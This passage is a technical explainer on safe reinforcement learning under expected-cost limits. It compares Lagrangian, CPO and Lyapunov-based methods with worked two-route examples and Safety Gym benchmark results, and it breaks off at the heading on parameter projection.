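# Lyapunov and barrier-function methods for reinforcement learning under a cost limit, compared with CVaR methods

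## What does a limit on expected cost ask of a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet while doing so. A common approach is to give the agent a second signal, a cost, and cap the average total cost of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Some algorithms enforce this cap with Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Others use barrier functions, which either penalise the agent as it nears the limit or keep it inside a set of safe states. A third family replaces the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. All three build on the same formal problem and on lessons from two simpler methods, the Lagrangian method and constrained policy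 optimization.

### A robot among hazards

A small robot drives on a flat floor toward a goal marked by a green circle. Whenever it enters the circle, a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles on the floor are hazard zones. The robot can physically drive through them, and the straight line to the goal often crosses one.

The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, which it reads from sensors: its speed, heading and distance to nearby objects. Its *action* is a pair of numbers, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, possibly at random, in each state. The robot earns *reward* for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. It incurs a *cost* of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone and 0 for every other step. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a total cost of 25 means the robot spent 2.5 per cent of the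 episode in hazard zones.

Most of the theory also discounts future rewards and costs, multiplying those t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its full value. A robot that spends 2.5 per cent of its time in hazard zones, spread evenly, then has a discounted total cost of about 2.5, compared with 25 for the plain sum. A limit on one total is therefore not interchangeable with a limit on the other, which matters when applying a theorem about one to a benchmark that measures the other.

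To choose actions well, the agent needs to estimate their future consequences. It does this with a *critic*, a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns the expected future reward or the expected future cost. Our robot needs one critic for reward and one for cost. The cost critic also shows how much higher or lower the expected future cost of an action is than that of the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Researchers call this difference the *cost advantage*, and it is positive for a turn towards a hazard zone.

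### The constrained problem, and when it has an exact solution

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the cost limit. The agent must

> maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces.

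Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost does not guarantee that an agent stays under a cost limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and nobody can tell beforehand which fine will produce which collision rate. The same problem appeared in experiments in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), where Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than its permitted zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

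Under a cost limit, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose our robot has two routes. The short one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the long one has a reward of 6 and no cost. With d = 25, always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long one wastes reward. The best policy takes the short route with probability 0.625, for an average cost of exactly 25 and an average reward of 8.5. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) concludes that the usual method, backward induction, which works back from the last step and fixes one best action per state, no longer finds the optimum. How much cost is acceptable in one state depends on how much the policy incurs in all the others.

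Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, avoids the difficulty by changing the unknowns to q(s, a), the expected (discounted) number of times the agent visits state s and takes action a there. Total reward is the sum of q(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, and total cost is the sum of q(s, a) × c(s, a), so both are linear in q. The visits must also be physically possible, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) writes as a conservation law in which the visits to a state at one step equal the visits that flow into it from the step before. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the formula for turning the best q into a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) / Σ q(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

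That recipe requires the transition probabilities, since the conservation law contains them, and one unknown for every state-action pair. For a small problem, the first requirement is manageable even without a model. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) assumes a simulator that returns a sample for any pair, and builds on the linear program. A robot that learns by driving around has no such simulator. The number of unknowns is the harder obstacle. Our robot has 2 controls, and its motion sensors return 12 numbers, not counting distances to objects. Cutting each of these 14 quantities into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ unknowns. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) name these obstacles as a main reason why CMDPs had not caught on in reinforcement learning.

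### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot in the example is Point, the simplest of three in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the suite's design. The other two robots are Car, which steers by driving two wheels at different speeds, and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can face three tasks: reaching goals (Goal), pressing the highlighted button among several (Button), and pushing a box to a target (Push). The things to avoid are hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Level 0 of each task has none of these, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Every episode starts from a new random layout, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

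As in the example, each step with an unsafe contact or position has a cost of 1, whatever the source, and every other step has a cost of 0. The suite sets no limit. Ray and colleagues chose d = 25 for their experiments, which used episodes of 1,000 steps, and that limit is still commonly used.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software link to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. It kept the three robots and added Racecar, which has realistic steering, and the four-legged Ant. New tasks include Circle, which rewards running round a circle that extends past the permitted zone, and a set of velocity tasks, in which a walking or swimming robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed threshold. Other tasks involve several agents or provide only camera input. The customary limit is still 25.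 For comparison, agents that Ji and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, averaged a cost of about 48 per episode on the level 1 Goal task with Point, 159 on level 2, and 399 on the level 1 Button task with Car.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost and adjusts the price until the limit holds. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

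1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost. Call the result Ĉ.
2. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.

The penalty λ rises while the limit is broken and falls while it is met, so nobody has to guess the right value. Here is an invented run with d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.

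| Batch | Average cost Ĉ | Ĉ − d | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 50 | +25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 40 | +15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | +5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 | −15 | 0.60 |

In each of the first four batches, the policy broke the limit while the agent was still learning, which is called a training violation. The multiplier λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it lags behind the cost. It was zero when the cost was highest and peaked only as the cost came down to the limit. By then λ was too large, so the cost kept falling and the robot gave up reward to stay further below the limit than required. As λ shrinks, the cost can rise above the limit again.

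The theory guarantees only that the policy at convergence satisfies the constraint, as both Achiam and colleagues and Chow and colleagues note. In the 2017 experiments, the four-legged robot on the circle task stayed roughly within its limit for some 350 training iterations. Then it learned to run, its cost rose sharply, and the multiplier could not adjust in time. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at a very high value, 1,000, on the tasks with a simple point robot, the limit held but reward could be much lower.

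Ji and colleagues start the Lagrange multiplier λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. They warn that a higher rate makes the cost oscillate, while a lower one slows convergence. They found that the cost was far above the limit for less of training when a PID controller adjusted λ using the current excess cost and its trend as well as the running sum of excesses.

The lag is still a problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) temporarily increases λ whenever the limit is broken. The increase is proportional to the current excess, and smaller where a slight change of policy changes the cost a lot. On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, this method finished under the limit every time, while PPO with a plain multiplier finished above it on four, mostly by a point or two. But because the increase starts only after a violation has occurred, it shortens violations and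 cannot rule them out.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. CPO computes a new multiplier at each update instead of keeping a running sum, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the policy.

Each update first limits how much the policy can change. The average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies' action probabilities can be at most a small amount δ. The robot will then visit nearly the same states as before, so data from the old policy can predict the new policy's cost. The predicted cost is the old cost plus 1/(1 − γ) times the new policy's average cost advantage.

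For a neural network even this prediction is awkward to work with, so CPO replaces it with a straight-line approximation in the network's parameters θ:

> (C(πₖ) − d) + b · (θ − θₖ) ≤ 0.

The first term is the current excess over the limit, and b is the gradient of the cost, the direction in parameter space in which the cost rises fastest. Among the steps that satisfy this inequality and the bound δ, CPO takes the one with the highest predicted reward. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the cost estimated from the sampled episodes is within the limit.

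Sometimes no permitted step can bring the predicted cost within the limit. For example, the cost might be 40 and the limit 25, while the largest allowed change would lower the predicted cost only to 33. CPO then takes a recovery step, which is chosen to lower cost as fast as possible, without regard to reward. It repeats this until a permitted step can meet the limit again.

Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for the idealised update, before the straight-line approximation. The new policy's cost can exceed d by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With the settings that Ji and colleagues use for CPO, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 × ε. A robot that never leaves the hazard zones has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about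 0.07. How safe CPO is in practice has to be measured in experiments.

Tests of whether CPO keeps to the cost limit better than Lagrangian methods have given mixed results. In the 2017 tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO held the cost near the limit, while the Lagrangian method went both above and below it. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods kept closer to the limit on Safety Gym. Averaged over its 18 tasks with costs, CPO exceeded the limit by 59 per cent as much as unconstrained PPO did, compared with about 2 or 3 per cent for two Lagrangian methods. CPO also collected far more reward, 78 per cent of PPO's compared with 24 and 33 per cent. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's excess cost to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues had used as a safety margin.

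Some of the gap comes from differences in implementation. On four navigation tasks, Ji and colleagues measured costs of 2 to 3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's released implementation of CPO, and 1.1 to 1.8 times with their own. They also found that CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit during training than that of PPO with a multiplier, which swung further above and below it. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues also found that CPO tends to overshoot the limit, finishing above 25 on three of four navigation tasks and reaching 33.3 on the worst. CPO aims to stay near the limit after every update, but on hard tasks it often exceeds it.

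### Three questions to ask of any method

Disputes like this one are easier to follow if three questions stay apart.

In a CMDP, the limit applies to the mean cost. The two-route policy above satisfies a limit of 25 although five episodes in eight cost 40. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes would reject it, because every episode in that tenth costs 40. A stricter requirement covers every state the system passes through. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety this way, as never entering an unsafe set, and only the long route meets that definition.

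A cost limit may apply only to the final policy, which is enough if all training happens in simulation, or after every update, which matters if a real robot does the learning. To account for cost during training, Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A run that keeps to a limit of 25 on average has a rate of 0.025. They concede that a run swinging between 0 and 50 would score the same as one that stays at 25. Belouadah and colleagues instead count how often the average cost of a training epoch exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30 per cent of training, which leaves out the period when the agent knows least. Ray and colleagues also raise a more basic difficulty that no score removes: an agent with no model and no memory of past data must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

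The Lagrangian method enforces the limit by penalizing cost, and CPO does so by restricting each policy update. An algorithm can also restrict the actions available in each state, or replace an action just before the robot carries it out.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A Lagrange multiplier can penalize CVaR as easily as the mean, but the limit is still guaranteed to hold only at convergence. A rule that checks actions in each state can enforce a limit on average cost over whole episodes, if it is possible to work out how much of the limit each state may use.

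## How does a Lyapunov function turn an episode's cost limit into a rule for each state?

The simplest rule for each state is to keep the expected cost from there on at or under the limit d, but following it can break the limit for the process as a whole. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example of this by Haviv. A process may be in bad states for at most 12.5 per cent of the time, averaged over all runs. Half the runs enter a region where the share is 20 per cent whatever action is taken. The other half reach a state with two options. One pays 20 dollars per step with 10 per cent of the time in bad states, and the other pays 10 dollars per step with no more than 5 per cent. Anyone who started in that state would take the 20 dollars, because 10 per cent is under the limit, but the average over all runs would then be 15 per cent.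 The limit in that state has to be 5 per cent to offset the 20 per cent in the other half of the runs.

Each state therefore needs its own budget, and the budgets have to fit together so that the starting state's budget is at most d. A Lyapunov function supplies these budgets. In control theory, this function is like the energy that a stable system keeps losing. Earlier reinforcement learning researchers had designed each Lyapunov function by hand. In 2018, Chow and colleagues replaced energy with a cost budget and built the function from a policy that already meets the limit.

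### The conditions on a Lyapunov function

That policy is the *baseline policy*, π_B. One candidate is the policy that minimises cost regardless of reward. If that policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it.

Write s₀ for the starting state, c(s) for the cost in state s, and s′ for the state that comes next. A Lyapunov function L assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

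1. L(s) is never negative, and it is 0 once the episode has ended.
2. In every state, L(s) ≥ c(s) + E[L(s′)], where the average is over the next states that the baseline policy produces.
3. At the start, L(s₀) ≤ d.

Condition 2 requires the budget in each state to cover the cost there plus the average budget of the states that follow. The baseline's expected future cost, C_B(s), meets all three conditions, with equality in condition 2, so at least one Lyapunov function always exists. The budget can be larger than d in states other than the start. With d = 25, a state in the middle of a large hazard zone might have a budget of 40, as long as the robot seldom gets there.

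Once L is fixed, call a policy π *permitted* if it satisfies the inequality of condition 2 with its own action probabilities in place of the baseline's:

> c(s) + Σₐ π(a|s) Σ P(s′|s, a) L(s′) ≤ L(s) in every state s.

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the inner sum runs over all s′. This is the rule for each state, and to apply it the agent needs only the cost of the present state and the budgets of the states one step away. The rule is also linear in the action probabilities, so finding the best permitted choice in a state is a small linear program.

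### Why every permitted policy meets the limit

The proof unrolls the inequality one step at a time.

1. At the start, the inequality gives L(s₀) ≥ c(s₀) + E[L(s₁)].
2. The inequality also holds at s₁, whichever state that turns out to be, so E[L(s₁)] ≥ E[c(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)]. Substituting this into the first line gives L(s₀) ≥ c(s₀) + E[c(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)].
3. Continue to the end of the episode. There L is 0, so the last term vanishes and only costs remain on the right. Their sum is C(π), the expected total cost.
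4. So C(π) ≤ L(s₀), and L(s₀) ≤ d by condition 3.

The argument holds even if π does not resemble the baseline. Unlike in CPO, the policy can change a great deal in one update, and the worst-case excess over the limit is zero. As with any CMDP limit, the guarantee covers only the mean cost.

The inequality must hold exactly in every state, which requires exact budgets and transition probabilities. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that the 2018 proofs cover only finite CMDPs with a known model. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether a Lyapunov function is valid under function approximation, for example by a neural network.

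The other requirement is that episodes end. The 2018 analysis assumes that every policy finishes within a fixed number of steps, T. A reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper called this very restrictive. If an episode can return to the same state once, it can return any number of times, so a fixed limit on steps means that no state can recur. The reviewer also noted that the paper's experiments do not seem to satisfy the assumption. A discount factor γ removes the need for it. Condition 2 becomes L(s) ≥ c(s) + γE[L(s′)], the leftover term after n steps shrinks with γⁿ, and the proof works for episodes of any length. The 2019 paper uses this form.

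### How the baseline can shut out the best policy

Every permitted policy is safe, but the best safe policy may not be permitted. In the earlier example, the short route has reward 10 and cost 40, the long route has reward 6 and cost 0, and d = 25. If each route is treated as a single state, an episode has one step at the start, where the robot chooses, and one on the route.

Suppose the baseline takes the short route one time in ten. Its expected cost is 4 and its reward is 6.4. If L is the baseline's future cost, the budgets are 4 at the start, 40 on the short route and 0 on the long one. A policy that takes the short route with probability p must satisfy 40p ≤ 4 at the start, so p can be at most 0.1. The robot cannot do better than the baseline, even though the baseline leaves 21 of the allowed 25 unused. This unused part, d − C(π_B), is the *slack*.

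Chow and colleagues bring the slack into play with an *auxiliary cost* e(s) ≥ 0. It is fictitious: the robot never incurs it, and it serves only to raise the budgets. L(s) is now the expected sum of c + e over the rest of the episode when the robot follows the baseline. Condition 2 still holds because e is not negative, and condition 3 holds as long as the expected total of e over an episode is no more than the slack. For a policy π, the rule for each state then reduces to

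> E[L(s′) under π] − E[L(s′) under π_B] ≤ e(s).

e(s) is how much less safe the choice in state s is allowed to be than the baseline's choice. If all 21 units of slack go to the start state, the rule there becomes 40p ≤ 25, which permits the best policy, p = 0.625.

### When the best policy is permitted

In the two-route example, it is obvious where the slack should go. For the general case, Chow and colleagues first prove a lemma that some auxiliary cost, possibly negative in some states, makes L equal to the future cost of the best policy π*, so that π* satisfies the rule with equality. But the formula for that auxiliary cost contains π*, the policy the algorithm is meant to find.

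They therefore replace it with an upper bound,

> e*(s) = 2 × T × c_max × TV(s),

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. TV(s) is the *total variation distance* between the baseline and the best policy in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically there and 1 if they have no action in common.

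Assumption 1 in the paper sets a ceiling on e*, and so on this distance. In every state, e*(s) must be at most the smaller of two quantities:

- slack / T. An episode adds e* to the budget at most T times, so this keeps L(s₀) within the limit.
- c_max × (T c_max − M) / (T c_max + M), where M is the highest expected cost that any policy can have from any state. Raising the budgets also raises those of the next states, which can make the best policy's choice look too costly one step earlier. This ceiling prevents that.

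Theorem 1 states that, under Assumption 1, the policies permitted by e* include a best one. Theorem 2 draws the consequence for planning. Backward induction, which a cost limit normally defeats, works again if the algorithm considers only permitted choices in each state:

> V(s) = max over permitted π of Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

This equation has exactly one solution, and V(s₀) is the highest expected reward that any policy can earn within the limit. Chow and colleagues describe this as the first result to connect optimality in a CMDP with Bellman's principle, the idea behind backward induction. Seven years earlier, Chong and colleagues had made another such connection for long-run averages, proving that the best policy from the start is still best at later states if the limit there is adjusted for the cost incurred on other branches.

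Checking Assumption 1 requires an estimate of the distance between the baseline and the best policy, and the best policy is unknown. Chow and colleagues concede that this is challenging, and a reviewer wrote that no computation could verify the condition. The auxiliary cost e* can't be computed either, because it depends on the same unknown distance.

The assumption is also much stricter than it looks. Let D be the largest distance in any state between the baseline and the best policy. Switching from one to the other at a single step changes the expected future cost by at most D × T × c_max. An episode has at most T steps, so the best policy's total cost can exceed the baseline's by at most D × T² × c_max. If the best policy uses the whole limit, this excess equals the slack, so the slack is also at most D × T² × c_max. But the first ceiling requires the slack to be at least twice that, 2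 × D × T² × c_max. Both bounds can hold only if D = 0, which means the baseline is already the best policy.

In the remaining problems, the best policy stays strictly under the limit. The limit does not reduce the achievable reward in these problems, because if a higher-cost policy earned more, mixing in a little of it would raise the reward without breaking the limit. So when a limit does reduce the achievable reward, Theorems 1 and 2 do not help get from a mediocre baseline to the best policy. The practical algorithms rely on the safety proof, which does not depend on either theorem.

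### Dividing the slack with a linear program

Since e* is out of reach, Chow and colleagues choose the largest auxiliary cost that the slack can cover. Let v(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in an episode under the baseline. The linear program is

> maximise Σ e(s) subject to Σ v(s) e(s) ≤ d − C(π_B) and e(s) ≥ 0.

They reason that a larger auxiliary cost permits more policies and so has a better chance of including the best one.

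This program maximizes the sum of e(s) over all states, and each unit of e(s) uses up v(s) units of slack. The exact solution therefore spends all the slack on the state that the baseline visits least, setting e(s) = slack / v(s) there and 0 in all other states. For example, if the slack is 3 and the baseline visits that state once in 100 episodes, e(s) is 300 there. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution.

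The alternative is to require the same e in every state. The largest possible value is then the slack divided by the expected length of an episode. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 2 and its episodes last 30 steps on average:

> e = (5 − 2) / 30 = 0.1 per step.

The budget in each state is the baseline's expected future cost plus 0.1 for every step it expects still to take. At the start, this is 2 + 3 = 5, exactly the limit. Suppose that in some state the baseline's action leads to an average budget of 1.0 and a shortcut leads to 1.5. Choosing the shortcut with probability p raises the average by 0.5p. The increase can be at most 0.1, so the robot may take the shortcut up to one time in five. When the expected length is hard to compute, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing the slack of 3 by the cap T instead. With a cap of 200 steps, e falls from 0.1 to 0.015. The policy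 is still safe, but the budget at the start is only 2.45, so most of the slack goes unused.

The way the algorithm divides the slack can determine whether the robot improves at all. The results below are for the two routes, with a baseline that takes the short route a tenth of the time.

| Where the slack of 21 goes | Auxiliary cost | Highest permitted p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
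| All to the start | 21 at the start | 0.625 | 8.5 |
| Evenly over both steps | 10.5 in every state | 0.3625 | 7.45 |
| All to the least-visited state | 210 on the short route | 0.1 | 6.4 |

The last row is the exact solution of the linear program. Its auxiliary cost is ten times that of the second row, but it permits no new policies. The budget on the short route rises from 40 to 250, but the robot has no choice to make there. At the start, where it does have a choice, the short route now counts as more dangerous, and the rule 250p ≤ 25 again gives p ≤ 0.1. So a larger auxiliary cost does not always permit more policies. The even division is cruder but leaves some slack at every decision, and the neural-network versions of the method use it.

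### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

One round with the even division gets the robot from a reward of 6.4 to 7.45. Its new policy also meets the limit, so it can serve as the next baseline. *Safe policy iteration* repeats this:

1. Take the current policy as the baseline, compute its slack, and build L from the linear program.
2. Compute the expected future reward of the current policy in every state.
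3. In every state, choose the permitted action probabilities with the highest expected reward, and make the result the current policy.

In the two-route example with even division, each round uses up half the remaining slack. Over three rounds, the probability of taking the short route rises from 0.1 to 0.3625, 0.494 and then 0.559, and the reward rises from 6.4 to 7.45, 7.98 and then 8.24. Both approach their best values, 0.625 and 8.5.

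Chow and colleagues prove three properties. The first is feasibility, meaning that if the current policy meets the limit, so does the next one. This follows from the unrolling argument and from the current policy being permitted, which ensures that step 3 always has at least one policy to choose from. The second is improvement. The new policy is the best of a set that contains the old one, so its expected reward is at least as high from every state.

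The third property is convergence. To prove it, Chow and colleagues add a *regulariser*, a small extra term that leaves an optimisation with a single solution, to the linear program and another to step 3. Without these terms, the algorithm could keep alternating between equally good policies. In the published version, they say the regulariser mainly breaks ties and name entropy, a measure of randomness, as a standard choice.

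The paper does not prove that the final policy is the best one, and the two-route example shows that this cannot be proved for the exact linear program. In that example, the auxiliary cost keeps p at 0.1 in every round. The policy is feasible, never gets worse and has converged, but it earns 6.4 when 8.5 was possible. The paper argues that Theorem 1 applies once the baseline is close enough to the best policy. But as the baseline improves, the slack shrinks, and so does the distance that the theorem allows. With even division, the distance in the two-route example is eight times too large in every round.

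*Safe value iteration* avoids evaluating each policy in full. It keeps an estimate of each action's future reward, updates it by one step using the best permitted choice in the next state, and then rebuilds L around the resulting policy. Chow and colleagues prove feasibility and convergence for this algorithm, but not that each policy is at least as good as the last.

Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration solve one small linear program per state in each round, whereas the standard method solves a single large one over all state-action pairs. On a grid of 60 by 60 cells, a round took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds, or about 25 minutes, and safe value iteration needed about 200, or 83 minutes. The single large program took more than two and a half hours, but it finds the exact optimum. A reviewer still considered the two algorithms very computationally demanding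 for a grid world.

### The planning test on a 25 by 25 grid

Chow and colleagues tested how good the policies are on a smaller grid of 625 cells. A robotic vehicle starts in one corner and has to reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. It moves one cell at a time in four directions, and with probability 0.05 it slips to a random neighbouring cell. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 and each move loses 1. Entering a cell with an obstacle has a cost of 1, the cost limit is 5, and an episode stops after 200 steps. The share of cells with obstacles varied from 0 to 50 per cent, and the results are averages over 20 trials. All the algorithms knew the rewards and transition probabilities, so this tested planning, not learning. Each started from the policy that minimises cost.

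Two of the rival methods replace the limit with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. The *step-wise surrogate* divides the limit equally among all possible steps, so the expected cost of the next step can never exceed 5/200 = 0.025. That rules out deliberately crossing an obstacle more than about one time in 40, even if the vehicle has crossed none so far. The *super-martingale surrogate*, which Gábor and Kalmár proposed in 1998, minimizes an upper bound on future cost in every state, ignoring reward, and then allows only policies that attain the minimum. Chow and colleagues ran each surrogate with both value iteration and policy iteration, and also included the Lagrangian method and the large linear program.

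| Method | Within the limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | At every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | At every density | Near the best with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Both surrogates | At every density | Hardly better than the starting policy |
| Lagrangian | Broke it as obstacles became denser | Near the best in most settings |

Comparing the surrogates with the Lyapunov algorithms shows the benefit of a budget for each state. The surrogates are as safe, but they fix their restrictions in advance and cannot move unused budget to states where it would increase reward. Chow and colleagues attribute both the decline of safe value iteration and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical instability.

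Safe policy iteration did well in this test even though it has no guarantee of optimality. However, the test used only one type of maze and started from the safest possible policy, which leaves the algorithm the most slack under the cost limit.

### Later rules for each state

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, object that the Lyapunov theory needs the distance to an unknown best policy. Their rule uses two estimates in each state: the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it arrives and the expected cost from there on. The sum of the two must stay within d. The agent learns the first estimate from ordinary episodes, much as it learns a cost critic, but looking backwards in time.

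The rule keeps every policy within the limit if successive policies differ by at most slack / (2T²c_max) in every state. The first ceiling in Assumption 1 sets the same maximum distance, but here the agent already has both policies, so it can easily check the condition. The objection applies only to Theorems 1 and 2, since safe policy iteration keeps to the limit whatever the distance to the best policy. Satija and colleagues have no proof of optimality either. Their rule is stricter than the original limit, and they do not establish how much reward this loses. In their test on a 12 by 12 grid, with neural networks for both methods, their agent kept to the limit better than a Lyapunov agent but earned somewhat less reward.

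Other work limits the probability of entering a hazard zone, for tasks in which a single entry is a failure and further entries don't matter. Chow and colleagues show how to express this as a CMDP by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the robot has entered a hazard yet. Only the first entry has a cost, so the expected cost is the probability of ever entering a hazard, and a limit of 0.05 means at most one failed episode in 20. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) applies the Lyapunov construction to this probability and obtains a sequence of policies that are safe in this sense and keep improving.

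A Lyapunov function gives a state the same budget on every visit, whether the robot has hit four obstacles on the way or none. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining budget part of the state, so two visits to the same cell can have different budgets. It identifies a set of safe combinations of state and budget, and proves that any policy that stays inside this set has an expected future cost no higher than its remaining budget. Such a policy satisfies the limit from the start, and the method doesn't need a baseline policy close to the best one. However, planning with a known model requires dividing the budget into discrete levels, which increases the number of states. With 50 levels, the grid's 625 cells would become 31,250 states.

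## How is the Lyapunov rule applied with neural networks and continuous actions?

Safe policy iteration solves a small linear program in every state and needs to know the transition probabilities. A robot that learns from camera images has too many states to go through one by one, and it doesn't know the probabilities. In 2018, Chow and colleagues used neural networks to avoid both problems for tasks with a handful of possible actions. A year later they extended the method to continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, is a revised version published in 2020. Each of these steps gives up part of the proof that every permitted policy meets the limit.

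### Safe DQN and safe DPI

The two algorithms from 2018 are *safe DQN*, which follows safe value iteration, and *safe DPI*, which follows safe policy iteration. DQN (deep Q-network) is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action with a neural network. Both safe algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and use them to train three critics. For an action a in state s, Q_R(s, a) estimates the future reward, Q_C(s, a) the future cost, and Q_T(s, a) the number of steps left in the episode.

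The third critic is there because the algorithms divide the slack evenly over the steps of an episode. If the baseline policy has an estimated cost of C_B and an estimated length of T_B from the start, then

> e = (d − C_B) / T_B and Q_L(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) + e × Q_T(s, a).

Q_L is the budget that an action requires. The critics learn from observed transitions, so the agent no longer needs the probabilities. For each state in a batch from the buffer, the algorithm then solves

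> maximise Σ π(a|s) Q_R(s, a) subject to Σ [π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)] Q_L(s, a) ≤ e.

On a grid with four moves, this program has four unknowns. Chow and colleagues also give a shortcut, which adds a small bonus for randomness, with weight τ, to the objective. The best action probabilities are then proportional to exp[(Q_R(s, a) − λ(s) Q_L(s, a)) / τ], and a one-dimensional search finds λ(s). λ(s) works like a Lagrange multiplier, but each state has its own, and the algorithm recomputes it from the current critics.

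The solutions cover only the states in the batch. To get a policy for all states, the algorithm trains one network to imitate these solutions (*policy distillation*). Training minimises the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the network's action probabilities differ from those in the linear programs' solutions. Safe DPI can also update the policy only part of the way towards the new one, which makes learning more stable.

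The test used the same 25 by 25 grid as the planning experiments, but the agents did not know how it worked. They saw either the number of their cell or an image of the map, and the cost limit was 1 or 5. Both algorithms earned good rewards, in some cases close to those of agents that ignored cost. Once they had found a policy within the limit, all later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian method often earned less and broke the limit more, even though Chow and colleagues had chosen its multiplier by an extensive search.

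These agents started from a randomised policy instead of the safest one, so the proof does not cover the period before they found a safe policy.

### Why continuous problems have infinitely many constraints

The Lyapunov rule is one inequality per state, so a state made up of continuous sensor readings gives infinitely many inequalities. If actions are continuous too, the sum over actions in each inequality becomes an integral, and the linear program has infinitely many unknowns. In a neural network, one set of parameters θ determines the actions in all states, so changing θ to satisfy the rule in one state can break it in another.

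Chow and colleagues therefore start from two policy gradient algorithms, which adjust θ in the direction that increases expected reward. PPO learns from episodes of the current policy, while DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) can also learn from older data in a replay buffer.

To divide the slack, they again give every state the same auxiliary cost e. With discounting, this adds e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ) to each budget. Setting that sum equal to the slack gives

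> e = (1 − γ)(d − C(π_B)).

Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 2.5, the baseline's discounted cost is 1.5 and γ = 0.99. Then e = (1 − 0.99) × (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.01. In any state, the new policy's choice may raise the expected future cost by at most 0.01 compared with the baseline's choice. All budgets rise by the same amount, 1, so the differences between them depend only on cost. The method therefore needs only an ordinary cost critic and no longer needs the critic for remaining steps.

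### Parameter projection and its link to CPO

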